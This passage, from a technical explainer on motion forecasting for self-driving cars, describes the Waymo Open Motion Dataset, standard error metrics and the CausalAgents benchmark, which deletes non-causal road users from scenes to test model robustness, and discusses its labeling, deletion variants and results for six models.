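# Robustness benchmarks for motion forecasting: CausalAgents and other tests under distribution shift

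## What a motion forecasting model predicts and how it is normally scored

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, is the task of predicting where road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent motion and a map of the road. In a self-driving car, perception software first turns sensor readings into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, collectively called "agents". The forecasting model predicts how these agents will move, and planning software uses the predictions to choose the car's own path. If the model predicts that the cyclist ahead will ride straight on but she turns left, the planner will leave room in the wrong place.

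Researchers usually judge a forecasting model by its average error on recorded traffic similar to its training data. Robustness benchmarks test the same model on scenes that have been altered, held out of training because they differ from the rest, or recorded in another place. The need for these tests depends on what the ordinary scores measure and what they leave out, so this section explains those scores, starting with the data.

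### One scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Much of this work uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which the self-driving company Waymo released in 2021. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built it from over 100,000 stretches of driving in six US cities, each 20 seconds long, as they describe in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, because in most recordings vehicles drive straight at constant speed. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, the recording car (the autonomous vehicle, or AV) was sometimes driven by a person and sometimes by software, and the data don't label which.

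Waymo cuts 9.1-second scenes from each stretch of recorded driving and samples them ten times a second, which gives 91 time steps per scene. The model receives the first 11 steps, which cover one second of history plus the present moment, and must predict the other 80, which cover the next eight seconds.

Every agent has a type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist) and a track. At each time step, the track gives the position and size of a box around the agent, its heading, its velocity and a validity flag. When sensors lose sight of an agent, for example because a truck hides a pedestrian for half a second, the flag is zero for those steps and, under Waymo's *tf.Example Format*, the other fields hold −1 as filler. A model should ignore anything with a zero flag, so *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deletes agents from scenes by setting their flags to zero.

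The map is a vector map, made up of lines and polygons rather than pixels. It contains lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps, and it comes with the state of each traffic signal and the lanes that signal controls. More than 32 agents appear in 46% of scenes, and more than 64 in 11%, but the standard task requires forecasts for at most eight.

Information about other agents makes these forecasts much more accurate. Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple network on agent histories alone and got an average error of 2.63 m for vehicles at eight seconds (measured by minADE, defined below). Adding a component that relates the agents to one another, still without map or signals, reduced the error to 1.67 m. Adding the map and signals as well reduced it to 1.34 m. With gains this large, training pushes a network to rely on other agents, whether the relationships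 it learns are sound or spurious.

### Several futures, one recording

A car waiting at a junction may pull out or yield, and one second of history often isn't enough to tell which. A model limited to a single path would tend to average the options and predict a car half out of the junction, which matches neither. So the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as p(*s*) = *f*(*o*), where the model *f* takes observations *o* from the last few seconds and produces a probability distribution over future states *s*. In practice the distribution is a short list of paths. *Motion Prediction*, the rules page for Waymo's public competition, allows up to six paths for each agent, each with a confidence value. The values need not sum to one, since Waymo uses only their order.

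Training such a model is difficult because the recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common remedy, "winner-take-all" training, which corrects the predicted path closest to the recording and leaves the rest weakly trained or untouched. As a result, models drift towards near-duplicate paths, and their confidence values no longer separate good paths from poor ones.

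Five designs recur in the robustness literature.

- MultiPath++ reads each track with an LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in a sequence step by step, and uses coordinates centred on the agent it is predicting.
- SceneTransformer is a transformer, a network that learns how strongly each part of its input should bear on every other part. It handles time and agents in separate layers and places the whole scene in one shared coordinate system.
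- Wayformer, another transformer, merges tracks, map and signals at the start and processes them together.
- MTR, short for Motion Transformer, starts from a set of likely destinations and refines a path towards each.
- AutoBot, a much smaller transformer, separates possible futures with a latent variable, a hidden switch whose settings stand for different outcomes.

The model names specify a design but not a size. Roelofs and colleagues ran Wayformer with 42 million parameters. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, the most recent robustness comparison, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran it with 15.1 million. They also cut MTR from 60 million parameters to 27.2 million because they had limited computing power. Two results for "Wayformer" may therefore come from networks of quite different sizes.

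### The standard scores

In this example, a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and a model predicts two possible paths for the next three seconds. Path A goes straight but a little too slowly, and path B veers left. Positions are in metres, and each distance is measured from the predicted position to the recorded one.

| Time | Recorded | Path A | Distance | Path B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
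| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (18, 0) | 2 | (17, 4) | 5 |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (27, 0) | 3 | (24, 8) | 10 |

Path A is off by 2 m on average and path B by 5 m. The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the smaller of the two, 2 m. In general, for K predicted paths over T time steps,

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖predicted position of path k at t − recorded position at t‖.

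The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, makes the same comparison at the last step only. Here it is 3 m.

Suppose the model had instead given path B a probability of 0.9 and path A only 0.1. The minADE would still be 2 m. Adding four more paths, all into oncoming traffic, would not change it either, because only the best of the six paths affects the score. An extra path can lower minADE but never raise it. Ettinger and colleagues confirmed this on their baseline, where minADE kept improving as they allowed more predictions, whether or not the model's probabilities favored the right ones.

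BrierFDE partly corrects this. It adds (1 − *p*)² to minFDE, where *p* is the probability the model gave to its closest path. In the example, BrierFDE is 3.81 m if *p* = 0.1 and 3.01 m if *p* = 0.9. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it changes the score only slightly when errors are several metres. In Navarro and colleagues' results for AutoBot, however, BrierFDE exceeds minFDE by 0.694 or 0.695 in every split of the data. A model that gives each of its six paths a probability of one sixth gets a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.694. AutoBot's probabilities therefore seem to have carried no information in that experiment, which neither minADE nor minFDE would have shown.

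Miss rate is the share of agents for which none of the predicted paths ends close enough to the agent's actual position. Waymo measures the error along the agent's direction of travel and across it, with a separate limit for each, so that a wrong speed and a wrong lane are treated differently. The limits depend on how far ahead the prediction reaches and on the agent's speed. Waymo halves them below 1.4 m/s, applies them in full above 11 m/s, and scales them linearly in between, so an agent moving at 6.2 m/s gets three quarters of the full limit.

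There are two measures of collisions. Waymo's overlap rate counts the cases in which an agent's box would intersect any other visible object if the agent followed its most confident predicted path. The collision rate used by Navarro and colleagues counts the scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of the path another agent actually took.

Waymo ranks models by soft mAP, a version of mean average precision (mAP), which comes from object detection and takes the model's confidence into account. To compute mAP, Waymo sorts agents into eight groups by the shape of their recorded path: straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn, right U-turn and stationary. Within each group, it lists all predicted paths from most to least confident. For each agent, the most confident path within the miss-rate limits is a true positive, and every other path is a false positive.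 Going down the list gives a curve of precision (the share of paths so far that are true positives) against recall (the share of agents the model has got right so far). The area under that curve is the group's average precision, and mAP is the mean over the eight groups, so a rare U-turn group counts as much as the much larger straight group. Soft mAP is calculated the same way, except that it ignores additional correct paths for the same agent instead of counting them as false positives.

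When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of predicted paths, mAP was highest with three paths for three- and five-second forecasts and with six paths for eight-second forecasts.

### Where the leaderboard stands

The five designs above date from 2021 and 2022, and newer models have surpassed them on ordinary accuracy. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo has announced no formal competition for 2026 but still accepts new entries to the leaderboards. Two 2026 papers, one by Zhou and colleagues and the other *UniMotion*, collect scores on the WOMD test set. In the table, an ensemble combines several trained models, and LiDAR means that the model also received laser-scanner data.

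| Model | Soft mAP (higher is better) | minADE in metres (lower is better) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (2022) | 0.4216 | 0.6050 | *UniMotion* |
| EDA | 0.4596 | 0.5718 | *UniMotion* |
| UniMotion | 0.4642 | 0.5718 | *UniMotion* |
| RMP-YOLO | 0.4673 | 0.5737 | *UniMotion* |
| ModeSeq, single model | 0.4487 | 0.5304 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ModeSeq, ensemble | 0.4737 | 0.5680 | Zhou and colleagues |
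| MTR v3, ensemble with LiDAR | 0.4967 | 0.5554 | Zhou and colleagues |

MTR v3, a successor of the 2022 model, has the highest Soft mAP in either paper, but the order of the models depends heavily on the metric. The single ModeSeq model has the lowest minADE in the table and the second-lowest Soft mAP. Combining several copies of it improved Soft mAP but worsened minADE. Small differences in Soft mAP across years also call for some caution, because Waymo changed how it sorts paths into the eight groups, with marginal effects on the scores, according to its *Motion Prediction* page for the 2024 competition.

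From MTR in 2022 to UniMotion in 2026, minADE fell by 3.3 cm, a small gain in absolute terms. Robustness tests have also lagged behind the leaderboard. In August 2026, Navarro and colleagues reported tests of AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and the reduced MTR, but none of the newer entries.

### Why a random test split repeats the training conditions

WOMD reserves 70% of its data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A model never trains on the test scenes, so a good score rules out plain memorisation. But the test scenes come from the same six cities, fleet and search for interesting encounters as the training scenes. If one training scene in a thousand shows an unusual kind of junction, about one test scene in a thousand will too. A model whose error is 5 m larger in those scenes than elsewhere has an average error only 5 mm higher as a result, which is less than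 a sixth of the gap between MTR and UniMotion.

A random split draws training and test scenes from one distribution, so the test score is a good estimate of the expected error under that distribution. A car on the road encounters a different distribution. "Distribution shift" is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in testing or use. Some shifts change which scenes appear, such as unfamiliar road layouts or denser traffic. Others change what people do in the same scene, for example when local driving habits or traffic rules differ, so a forecast that is right in one city can be wrong in another even though the input looks identical.

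A model trained on WOMD can also face a distribution shift in the same places where the data was collected. Waymo produced the WOMD tracks with offline software that could use later frames as well as earlier ones, so the tracks are noticeably cleaner than the output of a detector that has to work in real time. Wang and colleagues count this assumption of near-perfect input among the main differences between benchmarks and deployment.

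Navarro and colleagues showed that a random split is an easy test for a forecasting model. They randomly divided about 45,000 WOMD scenes and trained five models, including a deliberately naive one given only the AV's own track. Average minADE was 1.953 m on the validation scenes and 1.961 m on the test scenes, a rise of 0.4%. When they divided the same pool so that the test scenes differed from the training scenes in a chosen way, the rise was between 13% and 24%, depending on the difference they chose.

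### Three ways to go beyond it

Roelofs and colleagues sort robustness evaluation into slicing, perturbation and dataset shift. These methods differ in how much of the original test they keep, and those that keep less have greater drawbacks.

Slicing leaves the model, the scenes and the recorded paths unchanged. The evaluator only regroups the existing results by, say, the number of agents in the scene, the speed of the AV or the length of the available history. This takes little extra work, which is probably why it is the most common approach. However, it cannot test conditions that the dataset lacks, and slices tend to differ in several ways at once. For example, the full baseline of Ettinger and colleagues had a vehicle minADE of 1.34 m on WOMD's standard set and 2.42 m on its interactive validation set. Some unknown part of that gap comes from the scoring rather than the difficulty of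 interaction, because each prediction on the interactive set has to be right about both agents together. This is a stricter demand, and the baseline had not been trained for it.

A perturbation test changes the scene without changing the right answer. Let X be the scene, Y the path the AV actually took, and *f* the true relation between them. The evaluator looks for a change ΔX such that *f*(X + ΔX) = *f*(X) = Y, then checks whether the model's output also stays the same. Each scene is compared with its own altered version, so differences in difficulty between scenes don't affect the comparison. Roelofs and colleagues point out that the method suits forecasting better than image recognition, because a scene consists of separate tracks, and removing one is far cleaner than cutting an object out of a photograph. Other researchers have added synthetic sensor noise to the tracks. Ensuring that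 Y has not changed costs money, because someone has to judge, scene by scene, what the driver would have done. If that judgement is wrong, a model that reacts sensibly to the change will look fragile.

Dataset shift, in the narrower sense of a type of test, means running the same trained model on new scenes from another source, such as a different city, different weather or another company's fleet. This test comes closest of the three to what happens when a car enters a new area, but it is the most expensive because someone has to collect, annotate and release the recordings. A drop in the score is hard to interpret because roads, drivers, sensors and labelling methods all change together, and any of them could be responsible.

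Navarro and colleagues avoid part of this work by splitting an existing dataset. They hold out a distinctive portion of WOMD as the test set, so the format and track quality stay constant and they don't have to collect new data. However, this approach requires more training, because they must train a new copy of each model for every split.

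## Building test scenes by deleting agents that should not matter

CausalAgents, the perturbation benchmark that Roelofs and colleagues built on WOMD, removes road users from each scene that had no bearing on how the AV drove, such as cars parked behind a barrier. The recording alone does not show which agents those were, because nobody can replay the same ten seconds of traffic with one pedestrian missing. Roelofs and colleagues asked people to judge instead.

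### What the labelers marked

The labelers used a web browser to view the AV and its surroundings in 3D. They watched the full 20-second segments of the WOMD validation set instead of the 9.1-second scenes that models receive. Those scenes overlap, so labeling each one separately would have meant judging the same moments several times. The longer segments also showed labelers how an encounter turned out. The same labels apply to both the standard and the interactive validation sets, because both come from the same segments.

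Each labeler listed every car, cyclist or pedestrian that was causal to the AV at any time in the segment. The instructions define a causal agent as "one whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". An agent's likely actions count as well as its actual ones, so a child at the kerb is causal if a driver would slow down in case she stepped out, even if she stays where she is. An agent is non-causal if the driver would do the same without it. The benchmark mainly deletes non-causal agents, but labelers marked the causal ones because there are fewer of them and they tend to be closer to the AV and so easier to spot.

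Because the definition of a causal agent includes the words "at any time", some agents stay in scenes where deleting them would have been harmless. For example, a cyclist who matters only in the eighteenth second is labeled causal for the whole segment, so she stays in a scene cut from the first nine seconds. The definition also refers to a "human driver", which creates a small mismatch because software was driving in some of the recordings. For those, the labelers judged whether a person would have reacted, which may differ from what the AV did.

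### Why one vote out of five is enough

False negatives in the labeling damage the benchmark more than false positives. A false negative is a causal agent that no labeler marks, so the benchmark may delete it. If the AV stopped for a pedestrian who is then deleted, the recorded path shows the AV stopping on an empty road, and a model that sensibly predicts it will keep driving gets a large error. A false positive is an irrelevant agent, such as a parked car, that a labeler marks as causal. It stays in the scene, which makes the test slightly milder.

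Roelofs and colleagues therefore told labelers to include an agent when in doubt. They gave each segment to five people and treated an agent as causal if any of the five marked it. Suppose each labeler independently has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular causal agent. All five would then overlook it only 0.24% of the time, whereas a majority vote would miss it 16% of the time. The any-of-five rule also produces more false positives. If each labeler wrongly marks a given irrelevant agent 2% of the time, at least one of the five will do so 9.6% of the time.

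Those percentages are made up, and real labelers don't err independently. All five will miss an agent that the instructions discourage them from marking, and the CausalAgents instructions did this for agents further up a chain of influence. If the AV is behind a queue of five cars and the first one brakes, each car behind it may brake in turn. In ambiguous cases like this, Roelofs and colleagues expected labelers to mark only the car directly ahead of the AV, probably because such chains have no natural end. The first car may itself be braking for another queue, and five labelers could stop at five different cars. But if only the car directly ahead is marked, the other four count as non-causal and are deleted from the scene, although their speed may help to predict what that car will do.

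### How many agents are causal, and where they are

On average, 13% of the agents in a scene are causal, and in 93% of scenes fewer than 30% are. Causal agents are 28.4 m from the AV on average, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. If causal agents also make up 13% of all agents pooled across scenes, non-causal agents are about 52.5 m away on average.

Cyclists are the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues had not expected cyclists to come first. They reason that cyclists share the road with the AV and keep less strictly to road boundaries than cars do, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on sidewalks.

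Of the agents labeled causal, 24% received a vote from only one of the five labelers. According to the paper's main text, all five agreed on the majority of causal agents, while an appendix makes the weaker claim that most had more than one vote. The 24% must include both agents that one attentive labeler caught and agents that one overcautious labeler added, and vote counts can't separate the two. Requiring at least two votes would lower the average share of causal agents from 13% to roughly 10%. The released files keep each labeler's list separate, so a researcher can rebuild the benchmark with the stricter threshold and see whether the ranking of models changes.

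### The condition that a deletion must meet

Roelofs and colleagues call a deletion ΔX a *non-causal perturbation* if it meets the condition given earlier for perturbation tests, *f*(X + ΔX) = *f*(X) = Y, which means that the AV would have driven its recorded path in the altered scene too. For a forecasting model *f̂*, they define robustness as

*f̂*(X + ΔX) = *f̂*(X) = Ŷ for every non-causal ΔX,

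where Ŷ is the model's own prediction. Nothing in this definition requires Ŷ to be close to Y. A model that always predicts driving straight on at the current speed is perfectly robust, because it ignores every other agent. Robustness is therefore only worth having together with accuracy and some reaction to the agents that do matter.

The condition applies to all the deleted agents together, but labelers judge each agent separately. Suppose two pedestrians are standing in front of the AV, which would keep waiting if either one were removed but would drive off if both were. Under the written rule, an agent is non-causal if the driver would do the same without it. Read literally, this makes both pedestrians non-causal, and deleting both violates the condition. A labeler would almost certainly mark both as causal anyway, since each influences the driver, but the test then depends on the labeler's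 common sense as well as the rule.

The same idea appears in Waymo's *Robust behavior prediction neural networks through non-causal agent based augmentation*, a patent first applied for in March 2022. Its definition also covers additions, so an agent is non-causal if neither adding nor removing it would change the target's path. The patent also describes a milder perturbation that keeps the non-causal agents but adds random noise to their states. Roelofs and colleagues started with deletion because it most directly tests whether a model has learned which agents matter.

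### Four ways to delete agents from one scene

Roelofs and colleagues made four altered copies of the validation set. For example, an original scene might have 40 agents around the AV, five of them causal: the car ahead, an oncoming car about to turn, a cyclist, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a van stopped in the AV's lane. The only stationary agents would be the van and 17 parked cars, 18 in total.

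| Dataset | Agents deleted | Agents left | Is the recorded path still the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoveNoncausal | all 35 non-causal agents | 5 causal | Yes, if the labels are right |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | 5 random non-causal agents | 5 causal, 30 non-causal | Yes, if the labels are right |
| RemoveStatic | the van and 17 parked cars | 4 causal, 18 non-causal | Probably not, because the van is gone |
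| RemoveCausal | all 5 causal agents | 35 non-causal | Probably not |

RemoveNoncausal is the full test of whether a model depends on irrelevant agents, but it also makes the street much emptier, with five agents where there were 40. A model may fail because it relied on a particular parked car or because few of its training scenes were so empty, and we can't tell which from this dataset.

RemoveNoncausalEqual deletes as many non-causal agents as there are causal ones, so the scene stays busy. In this example, it and RemoveCausal each delete five agents, so if predictions change more under RemoveCausal, the number of deletions can't be the reason. Distance could still explain the difference, because causal agents are on average much closer to the AV. A model that gave more weight to nearby agents could show the desired pattern without identifying which agents matter.

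RemoveCausal is a sanity check. The AV might have driven differently without the causal agents, so a changed prediction is not a fault in the model. A model whose predictions do *not* change is probably not using information about the other agents. In a scene with no causal agents, neither RemoveCausal nor RemoveNoncausalEqual deletes anything, so such scenes bring the average change closer to zero in both datasets.

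RemoveStatic deletes every agent whose position changes by no more than 0.1 m, a tolerance that allows for sensor noise. It needs no human labels, so researchers can apply the same rule to the training data. But some stationary agents are causal, like the van in the example or a car waiting at a red light. Waymo's patent restricts its "static agents" to stationary non-causal ones, so removing them would leave the van in the scene.

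In the README for the data, Roelofs and colleagues recommend only RemoveNoncausal and RemoveNoncausalEqual as benchmarks and offer the other two as baselines.

### Checks before running a model

Deleting an agent by clearing its validity flag at every time step works only if the model ignores entries marked invalid. Suppose a network reads the position and speed fields without checking the flag. If the fields still hold their old values, the network receives the same input before and after the deletion and appears perfectly robust. If they hold the usual filler value of −1, the deleted agents become a cluster of nonexistent objects at one spot, and the network may look fragile because of a programming error. Roelofs and colleagues checked how each of their models handled the flag, and they ask other users to do the same. A simple check is to overwrite all invalid entries with random numbers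 and confirm that the predictions stay identical.

The labels exist only for the AV, because the cameras and laser scanners record the road from its position. An evaluator must therefore score the predicted path of the AV, rather than the paths of up to eight agents as in the standard WOMD task. A self-driving car mainly needs forecasts of other road users, and good performance in predicting the AV's path is only indirect evidence of how well a model forecasts theirs.

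The labels also cover only validation data, so anyone who used validation scores to decide when to stop training has already tuned the model on the original versions of the test scenes. To train on labeled deletions, researchers have to split the validation set. Roelofs and colleagues did this in one experiment, moving about 30,000 scenes, roughly 70% of the set, into training and testing on the rest.

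### Could software replace the labelers?

Labeling by hand is slow, but there are several automatic measures of relevance. *Rules* take the least work. In a patent, Waymo suggests classifying agents by whether they are stationary, their distance and their heading. These rules can be applied to any number of scenes, but they miss the stopped van, and a distance limit tight enough to exclude most irrelevant cars would also exclude some causal agents.

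Planners can take the rest of the scene into account. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019), by Refaat, Ding and colleagues, used one to find out which agents should get the most computing time on the car. Their planner looks for the plan that minimizes an objective while satisfying a constraint for each agent, and an agent is relevant if its constraint limits the plan. They also describe a method for planners whose inner workings are unknown, which measures the distance between a plan made for an empty road and one made with only agent *i* present.

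Roelofs and colleagues object that removing one agent at a time fails when two pedestrians block the road, because the planner still stops for the remaining one. They are right about removal, but the method for unknown planners starts from an empty road and adds one agent at a time. Either pedestrian alone makes the planner stop, so this method identifies both as relevant. It can fail when one agent matters only because another is present. Suppose a van blocks the AV's lane and a car is approaching in the next lane. Without the van, the AV has no reason to change lanes, so adding the car alone doesn't alter the plan, and the method rates the car as irrelevant. A person watching the video would see the AV wait for that car.

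*Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) uses *Shapley values*, which address both problems by averaging an agent's effect over the possible combinations of other agents. If either of two pedestrians is enough to stop the car, each gets half the credit. An exact calculation for 40 agents would involve about a trillion combinations, so large scenes require approximation. A more basic problem is that Shapley values computed on a forecasting model show which agents the model uses, but the benchmark is meant to find where these differ from the agents a driver would take into account, so it also requires identifying the driver's set.

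Learned causal graphs have a similar weakness. *Super Agents and Confounders* describes CRiTIC, a model that infers causal links from agents' past tracks and suppresses information from agents it classes as non-causal. The CRiTIC paper reports gains in robustness. But if the model's graph replaced the human labels, a spurious pattern in the training data could distort the test and the models being tested in the same way, so the errors would go unnoticed.

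Human judgement is therefore the better reference for now, although it is expensive and subjective. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using their labels to check automatic measures, and a later experiment gives the labels some outside support. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic simulator, on 4,393 scenes. They compared how realistic the other agents' motion was when the simulator controlled every agent and when the AV was forced to replay its recorded path. The realism score changed by an average of 0.025 for the agents that Waymo's simulation challenge normally evaluates, and by 0.042 for the human-labeled causal agents. The labels seem to identify agents that interact with the AV, although closeness to the AV may explain part of the difference. However, the experiment measured the AV's influence on the agents, while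 the labelers judged the agents' influence on the AV. Schofield and colleagues argue that the two usually occur together.

### What the released files contain

Waymo's download page still listed the labels and the altered validation sets in July 2026. The label file has one record per scene, containing the scene's identifier and a separate list of causal agents from each labeler. Each scene should have at least five lists. According to the README by Roelofs and colleagues, a list may repeat an agent, and a few entries are typing errors that don't match any agent format. A user has to merge the lists, remove duplicates and decide how to handle the mistyped entries. Discarding one is usually harmless if four other labelers marked the same agent, but if it was the agent's only vote, the agent may become a false negative.

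The public code repository contains the README, the label format definition and some standard documents, but no program for loading the data or computing scores. In 2026, the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms showed that the repository had not changed for more than three years. The index's page *GitHub / google-research/causal-agents issues and pull requests* listed two open user reports. In one, a user could not load an altered dataset. In the other, the field that lists the agents to predict had lost all its objects, which could break evaluation code written for the standard task.

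The altered copies of WOMD scenes date from 2022, so they presumably follow version 1.1, the current release at that time. Since then, version 1.2 has added driveways and spaced the map points further apart so that they cover more of the map, version 1.3.0 has improved the timing of traffic-light data, and Waymo released version 1.3.1 in October 2025. If a researcher compares a model's results on the newest original scenes with its results on the 2022 altered copies, the difference will include the effects of changes to the map and signals as well as the deletions. It is safer to match the labels to the current scenes by identifier, check that the agent identifiers still correspond, and then clear the validity flags again. Navarro and colleagues, who call the unlabeled agents "background agents", used the labels in this way to build one of their August 2026 splits.

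## Scoring a model before and after the deletion

To score a model on CausalAgents, an evaluator runs it twice on each scene, once with every agent present and once after the deletion, and compares both sets of predictions with the path the AV actually drove. Roelofs and colleagues did this on the 38,000 labeled scenes. Each model predicted six paths for the AV, and its error in a scene was minADE averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds.

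Roelofs and colleagues tested MultiPath++ (125 million parameters), Wayformer (42 million) and SceneTransformer (15 million). They trained one version of each to predict only the AV, because the labels cover no other agent. They also trained versions of MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer on all agents and added "All" to their names. SceneTransformer-All has a marginal version, which predicts each agent's future separately, and a joint version, which predicts futures for the whole scene at once. None of the six models is an ensemble.

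### Why the average error hides sensitivity

Suppose that deleting parked cars raises a model's minADE from 0.30 m to 0.50 m in one scene and lowers it from 0.50 m to 0.30 m in another. The average is 0.40 m before and after, so the mean change is zero, yet the parked cars made a difference of 0.20 m in both scenes. Roelofs and colleagues found so many scenes in which the error fell that they adopted a measure in which rises and falls can't cancel:

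Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |perturbed minADE(i) − original minADE(i)|,

where i runs over the n scenes. In the example, Abs(Δ) is 0.20 m. They also report a relative form, which divides Abs(Δ) by the average original minADE. Here that gives 50%, for a model whose average error has not changed at all.

The results for MultiPath++ show the same thing on real scenes. After RemoveNoncausal, which deletes all non-causal agents, its average minADE rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or about 5%. Abs(Δ) was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. The mean change is the total rise minus the total fall, and Abs(Δ) is their sum, so the rise and fall can be calculated from these two figures. Averaged over all scenes, the deletion added 0.080 m of error where predictions got worse and removed 0.061 m where they got better.

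The paper's headline result, a 25–38% relative change in minADE, is easy to misread as a rise in error. It is the range of relative Abs(Δ) across the six models, which counts both increases and decreases in error. Average error rose by only 2–8%. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024) uses the same measure under a more misleading name, "performance drop rate", and reports 21.5% for MTR, whose average error rose by only 6%.

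The smaller number measures how much accuracy a model loses on these scenes. Relative Abs(Δ) is better for checking whether the model depends on agents it should ignore, because a prediction that improves when a distant parked car is deleted also depended on that car.

### Results for the six models

The table shows the effect of RemoveNoncausal. Distances are in metres.

| Model | Original minADE | After deletion | Mean change | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) relative to original |
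|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | +0.019 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | +0.015 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | +0.013 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++-All | 0.900 | 0.945 | +0.045 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer-All, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | +0.011 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| SceneTransformer-All, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | +0.023 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

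Which model is most robust depends on the measure. SceneTransformer trained on the AV alone has the lowest Abs(Δ) and is also the most accurate. MultiPath++-All has the lowest relative sensitivity, but only because its original error is so large. In metres, its error changes more than that of any other model. For the same change in metres, a larger original error gives a lower relative sensitivity, so it makes little sense to rank models by relative sensitivity without also looking at their original error.

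Ranking the models by mean change gives yet another order. The joint SceneTransformer has the smallest rise in average error, 0.011 m, but the second-highest Abs(Δ) and the second-highest relative sensitivity. Its errors changed a lot, but the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. Roelofs and colleagues had not expected the joint form to be less robust than the marginal one. They guess that a model that predicts all agents together learns to give more weight to non-causal agents. That seems plausible, since the joint form must also predict the parked van and the distant pedestrian correctly, but they did not test it separately.

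### Causal and non-causal deletions compared

Roelofs and colleagues also ran all six models on the other three altered datasets. In the next table, the first two columns of numbers are averages over the six models. The mean change is calculated from the models' average errors before and after the deletion. The last column gives the share of scenes in which minADE fell, apparently for MultiPath++, since those percentages accompany its plots.

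| Deletion | Mean change (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Scenes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoveCausal | +0.042 | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| RemoveNoncausal | +0.021 | 0.131 | 43.0% |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | +0.003 | 0.051 | 49.6% |
| RemoveStatic | 0.000 | 0.089 | 51.0% |

Removing the causal agents has only a slightly larger effect, measured by Abs(Δ), than removing all the others. But causal agents make up only 13% of a typical scene, so RemoveNoncausal deletes far more agents than RemoveCausal. RemoveNoncausalEqual deletes the same number as RemoveCausal, and in that comparison the causal deletions have 2.8 times the effect. Across models, the ratio ranges from 2.2 for MultiPath++-All to 4.1 for the joint SceneTransformer. The models respond more to the agents that people marked as relevant, but those agents are also closer to the AV, which may account for some of the gap.

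RemoveCausal raises average error twice as much as RemoveNoncausal does, 0.042 m against 0.021 m. This makes sense, because the recorded path may be the wrong target once the causal agents are gone. Abs(Δ) is almost equal for the two deletions, so reporting it alone would hide this difference.

In RemoveStatic, which deletes every stationary agent, rises and falls in error cancelled so completely that the average over the six models was unchanged to the nearest millimetre. Average error fell for all three SceneTransformer models and rose for the other three. Yet the SceneTransformer models had a relative sensitivity of 17% to 24%. A researcher who looked only at average error might conclude that these models make no use of parked cars, or even that they predict better without them.

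Predictions improved in 42.7% of scenes under RemoveCausal, even though the deleted agents had influenced the driver. Part of this improvement is probably chance, because any change to the six predicted paths may bring the nearest one closer to the recording. The 49.6% improvement rate under RemoveNoncausalEqual is about what small random shifts would produce.

### A few scenes change a great deal

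In most scenes, minADE changed by no more than 0.1 m. Much of the average change came from a few scenes in which the error changed by more than 1 m, and sometimes by as much as 8 m. *Sim-to-real causal transfer* (Liu, Rahimi and colleagues, 2023) also describes recent models as partly resilient to such deletions.

For MultiPath++ under RemoveNoncausal, the standard deviation of the per-scene change is 0.21 m, about 1.5 times the mean of 0.141 m. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with this mean and standard deviation, at most about 6% of scenes can have changed by more than 1 m. That limit allows more than 2,000 of the 38,000 scenes, though the true number may be much lower.

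*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the same paper, opens with one of these scenes. The AV turned right, and before the deletion the closest of SceneTransformer's six paths was off by 0.282 m on average (its minADE). After the non-causal agents were deleted, none of the six paths turned right, and minADE rose to 4.17 m. A planner that relied on such a forecast for another car would not account for the turn. This scene adds only a tenth of a millimetre to an average over 38,000 scenes, so anyone judging a model for use on the road should look at the distribution of changes, or at least its largest values, as well as Abs(Δ).

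### Comparing predictions with each other

Abs(Δ) still depends only on distances from the recorded path. If a model's closest path ran 0.3 m to the left of the recorded one before the deletion and runs 0.3 m to the right afterwards, minADE is 0.3 m both times and the scene adds nothing to Abs(Δ). Changes in the other five paths count only if one of them becomes the closest. The recorded path is also only one of several reasonable ones, so the change in minADE depends partly on which one the driver chose.

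Roelofs and colleagues therefore added two measures that compare the original predictions directly with the new ones. The first is an intersection-over-union, or IoU. They lay all six original paths over a flat grid with cells of 0.5 m, note which cells the paths pass through, and do the same for the six new paths. Then

IoU = (cells occupied by both sets) / (cells occupied by either set).

A value of 1 means the two sets cover the same area, and 0 means they don't overlap. CausalAgents interpolates the paths to 100 points per second before counting cells, because a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second and would otherwise skip three out of every four cells.

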